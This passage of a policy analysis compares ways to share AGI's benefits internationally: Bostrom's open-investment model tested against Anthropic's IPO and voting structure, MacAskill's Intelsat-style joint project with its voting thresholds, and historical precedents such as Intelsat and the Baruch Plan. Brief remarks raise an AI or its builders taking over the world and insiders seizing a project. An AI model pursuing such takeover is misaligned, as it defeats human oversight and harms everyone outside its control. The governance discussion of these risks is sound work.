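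The payment might also be smaller than the follower expected. The host state could ban the company from selling abroad, which could halve the share price, and then nationalise the company at the lower price. Shareholders would probably get no compensation for the ban itself, because courts rarely treat ordinary regulation as a taking. In a national security crisis, the president can also freeze foreign assets under emergency laws. Bostrom notes that courts have often reviewed such freezes and that owners have sometimes received compensation later, but a follower could not wait years for a judgment during a confrontation.

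These gaps explain why he wants the host to promise in advance not to use nationalisation, special punitive taxes or forced sales, preferably in laws and treaties. But a treaty would have the same weakness that makes him prefer property law. All three promises also concern ownership, so a host could keep them and still refuse to sell the AI to its investors' countries, or use it against those countries.

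The promise about taxes leaves a wide range of rates unsettled. In reply to a critic, Bostrom says that the model could accommodate an extra 10 percentage points of tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, but not rates approaching 100%. If a company earns 100 and pays tax at the present American rate of 21%, the owner of a fifth of it has a claim to 15.8. At a rate of 60%, the claim falls to 8. The extra revenue goes to the host state, so a tax that looks fair to American voters would move money from the followers to the leader.

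### What the inequality figures measure

Bostrom argues that open investment would spread AGI's benefits more evenly than an American national project. He estimates that world stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 1 means that one person owns everything. A project owned by the United States alone would have a coefficient of 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake.

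The national project's score of 0.96 depends only on population. If a fraction p of the world's people own equal parts of something and everyone else owns nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, which gives 0.958. Open investment's score of 0.91 is the same as if 9% of people owned equal parts and everyone else owned nothing. On this measure, moving from a national project to open investment is like raising the proportion of owners from about one person in 24 to one in 11. That is an improvement, but the great majority would still own little or nothing.

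The same formula gives some odd rankings. China has about 17% of the world's people, so a Chinese national project with equal stakes for all its citizens would score about 0.83, considerably more equal than open investment. A project that Americans and citizens of the European Union owned equally would score 0.90, about the same as the stock market. Few people outside those countries would feel safer because of these scores. The coefficient measures how unequal the holdings are, but it doesn't reflect which country the owners live in, which matters a great deal to a follower.

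The comparison also assumes that ownership of AGI companies would be distributed like share ownership in general, but ownership of young technology companies is usually more concentrated. On the other hand, Bostrom points out that governments around the world would tax their citizens' dividends and spend some of the revenue on people who own nothing. He also doubts that Americans would have equal influence over a national project. Even Vice President Truman did not know what was going on during the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

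He presents the figures as a measure of influence as well as money, and here share classes matter. Suppose that seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, as they do at Anthropic, and that the other votes are as unequally spread as world stock ownership, with a Gini coefficient of G. The coefficient for votes is then

1 − 0.499 × (1 − G)

which comes to between 0.95 and 0.96. The advantage over an American national project almost disappears. Anthropic's actual arrangements are more concentrated still, because a separate trust elects most of the board.

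### Rivals that invest and build their own AI anyway

Bostrom concedes that countries such as China may run their own AGI projects even if they have invested heavily in American companies and trust the United States to respect their shares. The United States might still refuse to export its best AI. He says the financial stake available today is "certainly not enough" to make rivals give up their own projects.

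He claims only that shares might make rivals' projects somewhat smaller or less urgent, and that this is better than the realistic alternatives. If the United States ran a secret national programme, rivals would still want their own AI and would get no dividends. That comparison seems right. A stake might matter more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was likely to end in catastrophe, because a rival that already wanted to stop would find it easier to do so if it owned part of the project that continued. Even then, the rival would be stopping mainly because it feared the technology.

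The follower also has to pay for its shares, whereas in the earlier calculations it received part of the leader's output for free. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a fifth of Anthropic would cost $300 billion, and a state that bought it would give up other assets of equal value, so it would be no richer that day. Investors who expect enormous profits will already have bid up the price, so the follower gains only if AI turns out to be even more profitable than they expect.

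The shares still work as insurance. If a state-owned investment fund puts 20% of its money into AI companies and those shares lose half their value, the fund loses 10%. If AI takes off and the shares rise fiftyfold, the fund grows to almost 11 times its original size. The fund becomes rich in the case where its government most fears being left behind. A country with no savings cannot buy this insurance, so the people with the most reason to worry about losing their wages to AI may have the least protection.

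A follower that buys newly issued shares can also speed up the leader it fears, because its money helps pay for data centres. One critic of the model suggested that governments should buy only from existing shareholders, so that no new money reached the companies. In Anthropic's share sale, the company received about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion that investors paid, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company will use the money for general purposes, including computing capacity, and that it had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due within a year.

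### Critics and replies

Much of the published criticism appeared in the LessWrong comments on the paper, many of which Bostrom answered. Wei Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of contributing to the risk of human extinction. He objects that the model would reward founders and early investors with a huge fortune, or a large part of the future, for having made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that people invested under the existing rules and that society should be reluctant to confiscate their gains afterwards. He thinks praise and blame are better tools for judging them, and that progressive taxes could still reduce the largest fortunes.

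Another commenter would accept the model only if the companies spent most of the investment on safety research and existing owners' shares were massively diluted or redistributed. That would answer Dai's complaint, but it would show foreign investors that a government can reassign shares when it dislikes their owners, and the model works only if investors believe it can't.

Another objection is that insiders can benefit in ways that never appear in the accounts. The people who build a superintelligence might make it favour them over everyone else, including the other shareholders. Bostrom answers that officials and heads of charities also misuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. This is a fair reply to someone who would prefer a government project, but it is less comforting to a foreign shareholder, who would own a fifth of the company's declared profits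 and no share of what insiders obtained by other means.

Several commenters asked how the model would stop a company, or its AI, from taking over the world. Bostrom says that no governance model solves this, but that his provides two vetoes where a national project has only one, because the company can decline to build or release a system and the host government can forbid it. That is a real advantage for the host country's citizens, who might otherwise face a government that controlled AGI without any independent check, but foreigners hold neither veto. The guide on LessWrong, which includes judgements of its own where Bostrom gives none, lists investors among those who share in the project but names only the host government and the company's leaders as controlling it.

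Critics also doubt that the model could work in China, where investors have weaker legal protection. Bostrom replies that a Chinese version would by definition protect foreign shareholders, so weak courts make it less likely to exist but no less desirable. According to the guide on LessWrong, he also argues that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust the United States to honour its financial commitments. But defaulting on its bonds would badly damage a government's own finances. Cancelling foreigners' shares in an AGI company might bring in far more money and do less harm, so trust in the bonds is weak evidence that the shares would be safe.

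Bostrom agrees that his model is not for critics who want nobody to build AGI. He also intends it only for the period before full superintelligence, after which people might need different institutions. Followers might reasonably ask what happens after that period, when they would be weakest. He answers that a less hostile run-up would leave everyone in a better position to negotiate, perhaps with help from superintelligent advisers.

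### Anthropic as a test of the model

When Bostrom wrote the paper in 2025, Anthropic and xAI were both private. Large institutions in friendly countries could probably negotiate to buy a stake, but most other people could invest only indirectly, through listed companies that had invested in them. Both are now much easier to invest in. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has gone public, and Anthropic has since made an even larger offering (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares on offer for individual investors.

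Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion at that price. The public offering therefore covered only about 6% of the company. To reach a 20% cap, a state would have had to buy every share on offer and more than twice that number from other owners.

The October filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, warns that public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" by voting. New stock cannot dilute the seven co-founders' special share, which gives them no claim on profits. They also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the profits but still 50.1% of the votes.

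The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, chooses the other four. According to Zinner, the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and can serve any number of one-year terms. Lichtenberg lists the four current trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who sits on a panel that advises the American government on national security. Other countries have no right to appoint a trustee, though the current trustees may well care about people there.

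If a foreign state bought a fifth of the ordinary shares, it would have about 10% of the general vote, while the founders could fill all three of those board seats by themselves. Even an investor who bought every ordinary share could not elect a director as long as most of the founders agreed. If they could not agree, their special share would follow the ordinary shares' vote. The special share would disappear if fewer than three founders remained in their holding company for 90 days. The foreign state's general vote would then double to 20%, but the trust would still choose a majority of the board.

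Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and thinks they could overrule the trust with the employees' support. The trust would take over if enough founders left. Public shareholders do not control the company in either case.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, Zinner reports, but both hold a class of stock that has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares and no general vote. On the day the public offering closed, Anthropic sold another $26 billion of this non-voting stock to seven technology companies, including a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Several of the seven supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights that their shares do not give them, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing or remedies if it fails to pay rent. There is no evidence that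 they have used these rights to pressure the company. But a follower that makes something the leader needs may well get more influence from a supply contract than from a large block of shares.

In Bostrom's model, ownership of Anthropic now counts as fairly open, but control does not. Bostrom hoped that organisations working for all of humanity would own a significant part of any AGI company. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI is an example, and Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock, again without votes, into a Public Benefit Fund. The listing required no promise from the American government, which can still tax or nationalise the company as freely as before.

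### Foreign state funds and investment screening

Foreign governments have already made money from Anthropic. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, invested more than $4.5 billion over three rounds and owned about 1% of the company after the public offering, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026). At the offering price, that stake was worth about $15 billion. GIC intends to keep it, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). Qatar's fund bought more shares in a $65 billion funding round earlier in the year, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that MGX, an Emirati investment company, did similarly well.

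A small rich country can protect its income quite well this way. If Anthropic became a hundred times more valuable and GIC kept 1% of it, the stake would be worth $1.5 trillion, or about $250,000 for each of Singapore's six million residents. The same stake would be worth only about $1,100 for each person in China. A large country therefore needs a much larger stake to get the same protection, and large countries are also the ones the United States is least likely to welcome as major shareholders. Singapore, Qatar and the Emirates are all American partners, and none was likely to start a war over AGI, so their investments are weak evidence of whether shares would calm a real rival.

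A stake also shrinks as the company issues new shares, unless its owner keeps buying. Notable Capital, an American venture fund, invested when Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion. The company's value had risen about 24-fold by the public offering, but Le Fil IA reports that Notable's holding grew only about 15-fold. This implies that new shares cut Notable's fraction of the company by nearly 40% in under two years. Notable still profited, because each of its shares is worth far more than it paid, but a follower cares about its fraction of the whole. The same dilution would reduce a 20% stake to about 12%. If the company made up the leader's entire economy, the ceiling on the leader's advantage would rise from 4:1 to about 7:1.

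American law makes it much easier for foreigners to buy a share of a company's profits than control of the company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. Bostrom explains that it can block a foreign bid for control, and sometimes a significant minority stake. It can also approve a purchase on conditions, such as limits on the foreign owner's voting rights or access to information.

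A 2018 law lets the committee review some investments that fall well short of control. If a company makes critical technology, the committee can review even a small stake that gives a foreign investor a board seat, the right to attend board meetings, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions about the technology. An investor that buys 10% or less of a company's voting stock purely as a passive investment usually faces no review for control. A foreign government that wants only profits can therefore invest fairly easily, but it faces more obstacles with each right that would help it see or influence what the company is doing.

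These rules sensibly guard against a rival using a board seat to pass research secrets to its own laboratories, or to vote to delay a system that the American armed forces needed. But they also undercut the part of Bostrom's proposal that might reassure a rival most, his claim that rivals would have at least some say, through their votes, in how companies develop AGI and which products they sell. Under present law, a rival state that bought 20% of a leading AI company with full voting rights could expect a long review and probably a refusal. It might be allowed to keep the financial rights, but it would remain as exposed as before to whatever the company builds.

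### Stakes for the American public

Several American proposals would give citizens a stake in AI companies. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, which would invest on the public's behalf. Press reports have described a public stake of 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that companies transfer 50% of their stock to the public, along with votes and board seats.

The table uses Anthropic to illustrate what such stakes might mean, and is not part of any of the proposals. It assumes that the company is worth $1.5 trillion and that all 340 million Americans share the public stake equally. It also assumes that the stock comes from every existing owner in proportion, or from new shares that dilute them all, and that private ownership of the rest has a Gini coefficient of 0.9 among Americans, in line with Trammell's estimate for public companies.

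| | 5% public stake | 50% public stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $75 billion | $750 billion |
| Value per American | about $220 | about $2,200 |
| Gini coefficient of ownership among Americans | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| What remains of a 20% foreign stake | 19% | 10% |

A 5% stake would hardly change who owns the company, but a 50% stake would make ownership at home far more equal. Neither would bring in much income at first, because Anthropic plans no dividends. If the company became a hundred times more valuable, the larger stake would be worth about $220,000 per person. That could replace a good deal of the wages of Americans who lost their jobs to AI. It would also give them some protection if nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

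Voting rights would strongly affect how much power came with the money. Under Anthropic's present charter, half of the ordinary shares would carry about a quarter of the general vote and would not be enough to elect a single director against the founders. The board seats in Sanders's proposal would avoid this problem because the public's representatives would not have to win an election that the founders control. They might insist on safer products or better treatment of displaced workers.

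Foreign rivals would gain nothing from a public stake. It moves wealth from some people in the leading country to others, so the country has the same output and the same ability to buy weapons or computing hardware. The leader in the earlier growth example would still be 105 times richer after twenty years. But as the last row of the table shows, an uncompensated transfer of half the stock would take half of what foreign shareholders owned, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to expropriate them.

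The shift in control might also alarm a rival. A company partly directed by American officials would have less freedom to refuse when the armed forces asked for its help, so Bostrom's two vetoes would begin to merge. American voters might use their new influence to restrain the company, but they would be deciding which risks they were willing to run, and a follower could not count on them to give its safety as much weight as their own.

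A domestic stake might help foreigners in one way. Bostrom worries that people who feel left out will resent a fabulously rich AI company, so he would like states and pension funds to own part of it. Voters who received a regular payment from the company might be less tempted to support a politician who promised to seize it. But these voters, like company insiders, would gain if the state cancelled only the foreigners' shares. If foreigners owned 20% of the company, cancelling their shares would raise every household's payment by a quarter, and the people who lost out would have no vote in American elections.

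## AI projects owned by several governments

A government that owns shares in an AI company has to rely on the founders and the host state to decide how the company uses its AI. In a joint project, several governments own the AI themselves, and a treaty gives each of them votes on when to release a system and on what terms. They still receive profits. A government that feared a new system could try to stop its release, instead of suing for compensation in the host's courts afterwards. How much this protects a follower depends on the voting rules and on what happens if the strongest member ignores a vote.

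### The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an unusually concrete design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, through which governments jointly owned communications satellites, but expects many of the details to be wrong.

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries could buy in later, including China. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, because this makes China more likely to join.

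| Owner | Part of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries yes, companies and individuals no |

A country is in good standing if it has neither trained very large AI models without permission nor attacked a member. Half of the 10% goes to these countries in equal shares, and the other half in proportion to their populations. China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9% of the project.

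Members pay in proportion to their shares. MacAskill writes that, on present trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the countries in good standing paid nothing for their tenth of the shares, the United States would owe about $578 billion of that, the other founders $167 billion between them, and the later buyers $256 billion.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the AI, but the project would own the resulting models. Member countries would agree not to train any model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved it. The project would check that any model it approved could not do much AI research by itself.

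MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner because it would also give the project a long enough lead to pause for months at a dangerous moment. A country outside the project would face a leader growing even faster than before.

### Who can pass a decision and who can block it

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include which company builds the AI, what values and loyalties it may have, when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), who is in good standing, how to enforce the rules, and whether to amend the treaty.

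The table assumes that countries buy all of the 23% and that every share held by a country carries a vote.

| Who votes in favour | Votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| United States and countries in good standing | 62% | Passes | Fails |
| United States and all other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| United States and later buyers | 75% | Passes | Passes only if five other founders also agree |
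| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The United States can therefore decide ordinary matters by itself and block any decision. The eight other founders have no power over ordinary matters, but any four of them can block a major decision. If the eight split their 15% equally, those four would own only 7.5% of the project.

The rest of the world has almost no power. If all nine founders agree, they have 67% of the votes, a third of a percentage point more than they need. Even if China bought the whole 23% and persuaded every country in good standing to vote with it, it would still lose. If the eight smaller founders always voted together, nobody else's votes could change a major decision.

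MacAskill chose these proportions because he doubts that the United States would accept less. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. This addresses much of what a follower fears, since four worried founders could refuse to deploy a system built for cyberattacks. But they probably could not stop the project from building it, because the size and aims of the next training run are not on the list of major decisions. The project must also agree, by a two-thirds vote, on a safety policy for developing AI, and a strict policy might give the other founders some say before a system is built.

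Enforcement is a bigger weakness because it needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto any action against itself. The United States might also be able to exempt its own companies from the ban by its own vote, because raising the limit on outside training, or approving a company's request to exceed it, seems to be an ordinary decision unless it counts as enforcement.

The shares would also leave the founders financially unequal. If the project came to earn nearly all the world's income, the United States would receive 3.5 times as much as the other eight founders combined, and 28 times as much as each of them on average. The other eight would have to rely mainly on the four-founder veto for protection.

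### Gaps in the rules

The American position could become much stronger if companies buy the 23%. Their shares carry no votes, and the proposal does not settle whether to leave those shares out when calculating two-thirds. If the project leaves them out, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and can reach two-thirds alone. If the project counts them, a major decision still needs about 67 votes, but only 77 can be cast. The eight other founders could then block it by withholding their 15 votes.

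The same problem would arise on the project's first day, before anyone had bought the 23%, because the shares go on sale in stages.

The rule that six founders must agree would prevent the United States from using this advantage, but MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, the United States could deploy a model even if all eight partners objected. It could do so alone if the non-voting shares did not count, or with the help of the later buyers. A government that joined to have a veto would need the treaty to include the six-founder rule.

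The proposal also leaves unclear whether the countries in good standing would vote with their 10%. It ties votes to shares, but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. The governing board would include only countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would be far too small for a seat.

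### Why the United States shared its satellites

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the history behind the proposal. In 1962 the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. Congress instead created a private company, Comsat, to build one with other countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded Intelsat in August 1964. Members invested money and received satellite service, a financial return and free use of the technical information. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

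Forethought puts the starting American share of the votes at 60.1%. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61%, with 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. New members could take up to 17% of the total, and the existing members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall from 61% to no lower than 50.6%. Had it started at 60.1%, it could have fallen just below half.

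Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellite, needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points, so at least one European country had to agree. On some questions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without a decision. So if the other three supported the Americans, the Europeans could delay a launch but not stop it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

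This rule was more robust than MacAskill's. It required a fixed number of votes in addition to the largest member's, so the United States could never have met it alone, however many shares went unsold.

The 1964 terms were temporary, and a permanent agreement replaced them in February 1973. Under it, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), substantive decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three of the governors on the board, regardless of how many votes those governors held. The United States could no longer block a decision without the support of three other governors. Comsat also lost its role as manager of the system.

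Nobody forced the United States to share. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. The American government had its own reasons:

- It was losing the space race and wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries, and a system imposed by one country would have impressed them less.
- It wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly, which would probably have served the profitable routes between rich countries.
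- It needed foreign governments to permit ground stations and to set aside radio frequencies.

American negotiators also expected their technological lead to shrink. They cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite, and were willing to trade later influence for control at the start. They got the high-orbit satellites they wanted, which could serve poor countries through cheaper ground stations.

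The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's serious competition came from national and regional satellites and later from fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to win friends through satellites, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### A weak test for AGI

Intelsat shows that a leading country may share control of a valuable technology if it expects to benefit. But no member could have used the satellites to conquer the others. If the United States had seized the system in 1970, it would have owned a telephone and television network that the Europeans could have replaced with cables. Armed forces built their own separate satellites, so the governments never had to share the most dangerous part of the technology. Even so, American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information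 from military systems.

The two technologies also differ in who expects to grow stronger. In 1964 the Europeans could accept poor terms because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. MacAskill proposes that the members negotiate permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. At the growth rates in the earlier example, partners that started as equals of the United States would be a third as strong as it after five years. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance is growing.

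American AI depends on allies in a way that American satellites did not. Nobody can currently replace TSMC's chips or the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes. The Dutch government could block exports of those machines unless the Netherlands got a vote. MacAskill lists other threats allies could make together, such as closing their markets to American AI or forbidding their citizens to work on it. He thinks these threats would persuade Washington more easily because he asks it to give up so little.

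This bargaining power would fade once the United States had enough chips or its own factories to make them. Allies are therefore best placed to demand votes before AGI exists, though the US government may see less need to offer them at that stage.

### A shared laboratory or a single consortium

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, is another common model. Each member state has one vote on its council, though richer countries pay more. CERN publishes its results and does no military work. If the nine founders of MacAskill's project each had one vote, the American share of the vote would fall from 52% to 11%, and any five countries could outvote the other four.

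The United States would be unlikely to accept one vote per country. Forethought adds that in a project open to the whole world, this would give each of around a hundred smaller states at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. It also rejects one vote per person, because after AGI a country might win control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It therefore prefers fixed, weighted votes.

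Publishing everything is also riskier for AI than for particle physics, because any group that wanted help with a biological weapon could use a published model. A country that is behind in AI could also use the model without asking permission, which would narrow the gap in capability better than a dividend would.

Seven countries launched the European Future AI Lab, a shared laboratory of modest scale, in December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit that combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab has over €1 billion in initial funding, is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, and aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers.

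Anthropic alone spent about five times that much on computing in the second quarter of 2026. The new laboratory could train researchers and might find cheaper methods, but at this size it will not keep Europe level with the leader. It could still begin to improve Europe's bargaining position. MacAskill compares such an effort with Airbus, the joint European venture that overtook the American aircraft maker Boeing.

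The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other such work, fund the consortium together and share the benefits fairly. The purpose is safety, because a consortium without competitors could take as long as it needs. MacAskill wants a similar monopoly but gives one country most of the control. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis hoped for a more equal arrangement, but they deliberately did not address how to get governments to agree to the ban.

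In *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, Bullock (2025) imagines a single AGI under a global agency, with support from the United Nations, an engineering association, governments and companies. He sees large possible benefits but lists ten challenges, including centralised power, poor representation and resistance from private companies. MacAskill thinks a UN project would be more legitimate than his own proposal but less feasible, partly because the Security Council might deadlock.

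Governments have so far publicly asked for much less than ownership. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. An inspector could warn a follower about a dangerous system, but would not give the follower a share of the profits or a vote on deployment.

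### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect other atomic activities. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

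Within days, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

Each plan required the rival country to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories and give up its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. Even if both countries had kept all their promises, only the Americans would have known from experience how to make a bomb.

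The commission backed the American approach at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A better order of steps might not have saved the plan, because the Soviet programme was already under way and Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the plan offered.

A similar dispute could arise over AGI. A rival that joined MacAskill's project would close its own leading AI programme at the start, and its researchers would disperse. American companies would keep working under contract, and half the project's computing capacity would be in the United States. The main sacrifice for the United States would come later, when it would have to obey a vote that went against it at a time when it might gain most from disobeying.

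The American officials and scientists whose report formed the basis for Baruch's plan wanted to spread the atomic plants among many countries, so that any government that seized those on its territory would know that others had plants too. MacAskill similarly spreads data centres among the founders, but this works less well for AI because a model, unlike uranium, can be copied in full from a single data centre. His plan therefore also calls for kill switches and for dividing the encrypted model among the founders.

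### Speed and secrecy

A project run by committee can be slow, and might therefore fall behind a rival or handle a dangerous system badly. MacAskill replies that the United States would make most decisions alone. Intelsat's founders also took only two years to get from the American law to a signed agreement, because few parties were negotiating and they postponed the hardest questions. But the permanent agreement took four years, from 1969 to 1973, and an economy growing at 30% a year would almost triple in that time.

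More members also mean more people who could leak or steal the technology. The physicist Klaus Fuchs came to the Manhattan Project with the British delegation and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. But Theodore Hall, an American, also passed secrets to the Soviets, so keeping foreigners out would not have kept the bomb secret.

MacAskill starts with the Five Eyes because they already know how to share secrets. Forethought suggests giving full technical access to a few founding members and less to everyone else. This would make theft harder, but a member that could not examine a model would struggle to judge whether to vote for its release. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends planning in detail how to respond if a model is stolen or insiders try to seize power.

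### Power inside the project

A successful project would have no competitors, so whoever controlled it might control everything else. Forethought thinks this is a reason to put several governments in charge. If one became authoritarian, the others could resist, and each would demand safeguards because it feared the rest. MacAskill's draft would also forbid member governments from making the AI loyal to any one country or person.

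Forethought favours a coalition of democracies over one that includes the whole world. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that most of the improvement comes from replacing one ruler with governments that represent hundreds of millions of people, and that including everyone else adds comparatively little. This is a reasonable argument about avoiding dictatorship, but it is less reassuring for the billions of people whose governments would have no effective vote.

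The safeguards also depend on the members staying independent of one another. Eight governments that relied on the United States for defence, trade and access to AI might hesitate to use their veto. If the United States took over the project anyway, the ban on outside training would leave them without an AI programme of their own. With well-regulated private companies, there would at least be several centres of power, though all of them might be American.

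MacAskill himself lists concentration of power among his main hesitations. According to the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he has since become more doubtful about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up less dramatically than he feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI behave as intended.

### Leaving China out

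A project without China as a founder might provoke the race it was meant to prevent. MacAskill assumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, so he proposes letting it join later. If China stayed out but stopped training the largest models, it would receive some of the profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty. Countries that refused both offers would lose all AI-related trade.

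Whether a government would join such a project depends largely on what it must give up. Suppose China thinks it has a 40% chance of staying independent if it keeps its own AI programme. If it joins the project, it expects a 95% chance if the United States obeys the rules and a 5% chance if it does not. China should then join only if it thinks the United States is at least 39% likely to obey. A small country with no programme, and only a 10% chance of staying independent by itself, should join if it thinks the United States is more than about 6% likely to obey.

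These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why small allies would probably find the offer much easier to accept than China would. China could not block any decision, so it would have to trust the United States and eight of its allies to protect Chinese interests. A veto would make joining more attractive, but it would let China hold up the release of a defence against its own weapons. The United States would probably rather build AGI alone than accept that.

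## Agreements to share AI access, computing power and income

A leader that refuses to give followers a vote over its AI may still sign a treaty that gives them money, AI services or computer chips. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three things a country can share: the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models), access to finished AI systems, and the financial proceeds.

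### Money, access and resources

The table takes examples from that report and adds their likely effect on the growth gap.

| What the leader shares | Effect on the growth gap | Can the leader take it back? | Dangerous capability it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments | Limits the gap in income, but not necessarily in capability | It can stop future payments | Very little, unless the money buys AI |
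| Use of a model over the internet | Raises the follower's output while access lasts | Yes, within hours | Some, though the leader can filter and monitor requests |
| Time on the leader's computers | Helps the follower build and run its own AI | Yes, within hours | More, though the leader can check how the follower uses the time |
| Chips | The same, until the chips wear out | It can stop new deliveries | More again, because the follower runs the chips itself |
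| A model that anyone can download | Raises output, but less each year as the model goes out of date | No | Everything the model can do |
| Training methods and expertise | Lets the follower improve AI by itself | No | The ability to make new systems |

Money is the most flexible thing to share, because the recipient can spend it on anything. It can come from the company pledges and shares discussed earlier or from foreign aid. Rich countries have a poor record on aid. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. A leader that met the target and gave all the money to one follower could still end up with 142 times the follower's resources.

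Access is easier for the leader to share, since its companies want customers anyway. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model by a software developer cost about $18 a month. That was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, but prices were falling quickly. Dennis and colleagues' first objection to benefit sharing is therefore that it may be redundant, because the market may spread AI without a treaty. But the market does not reach every country. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, Russia and Iran, which include the leader's main rivals.

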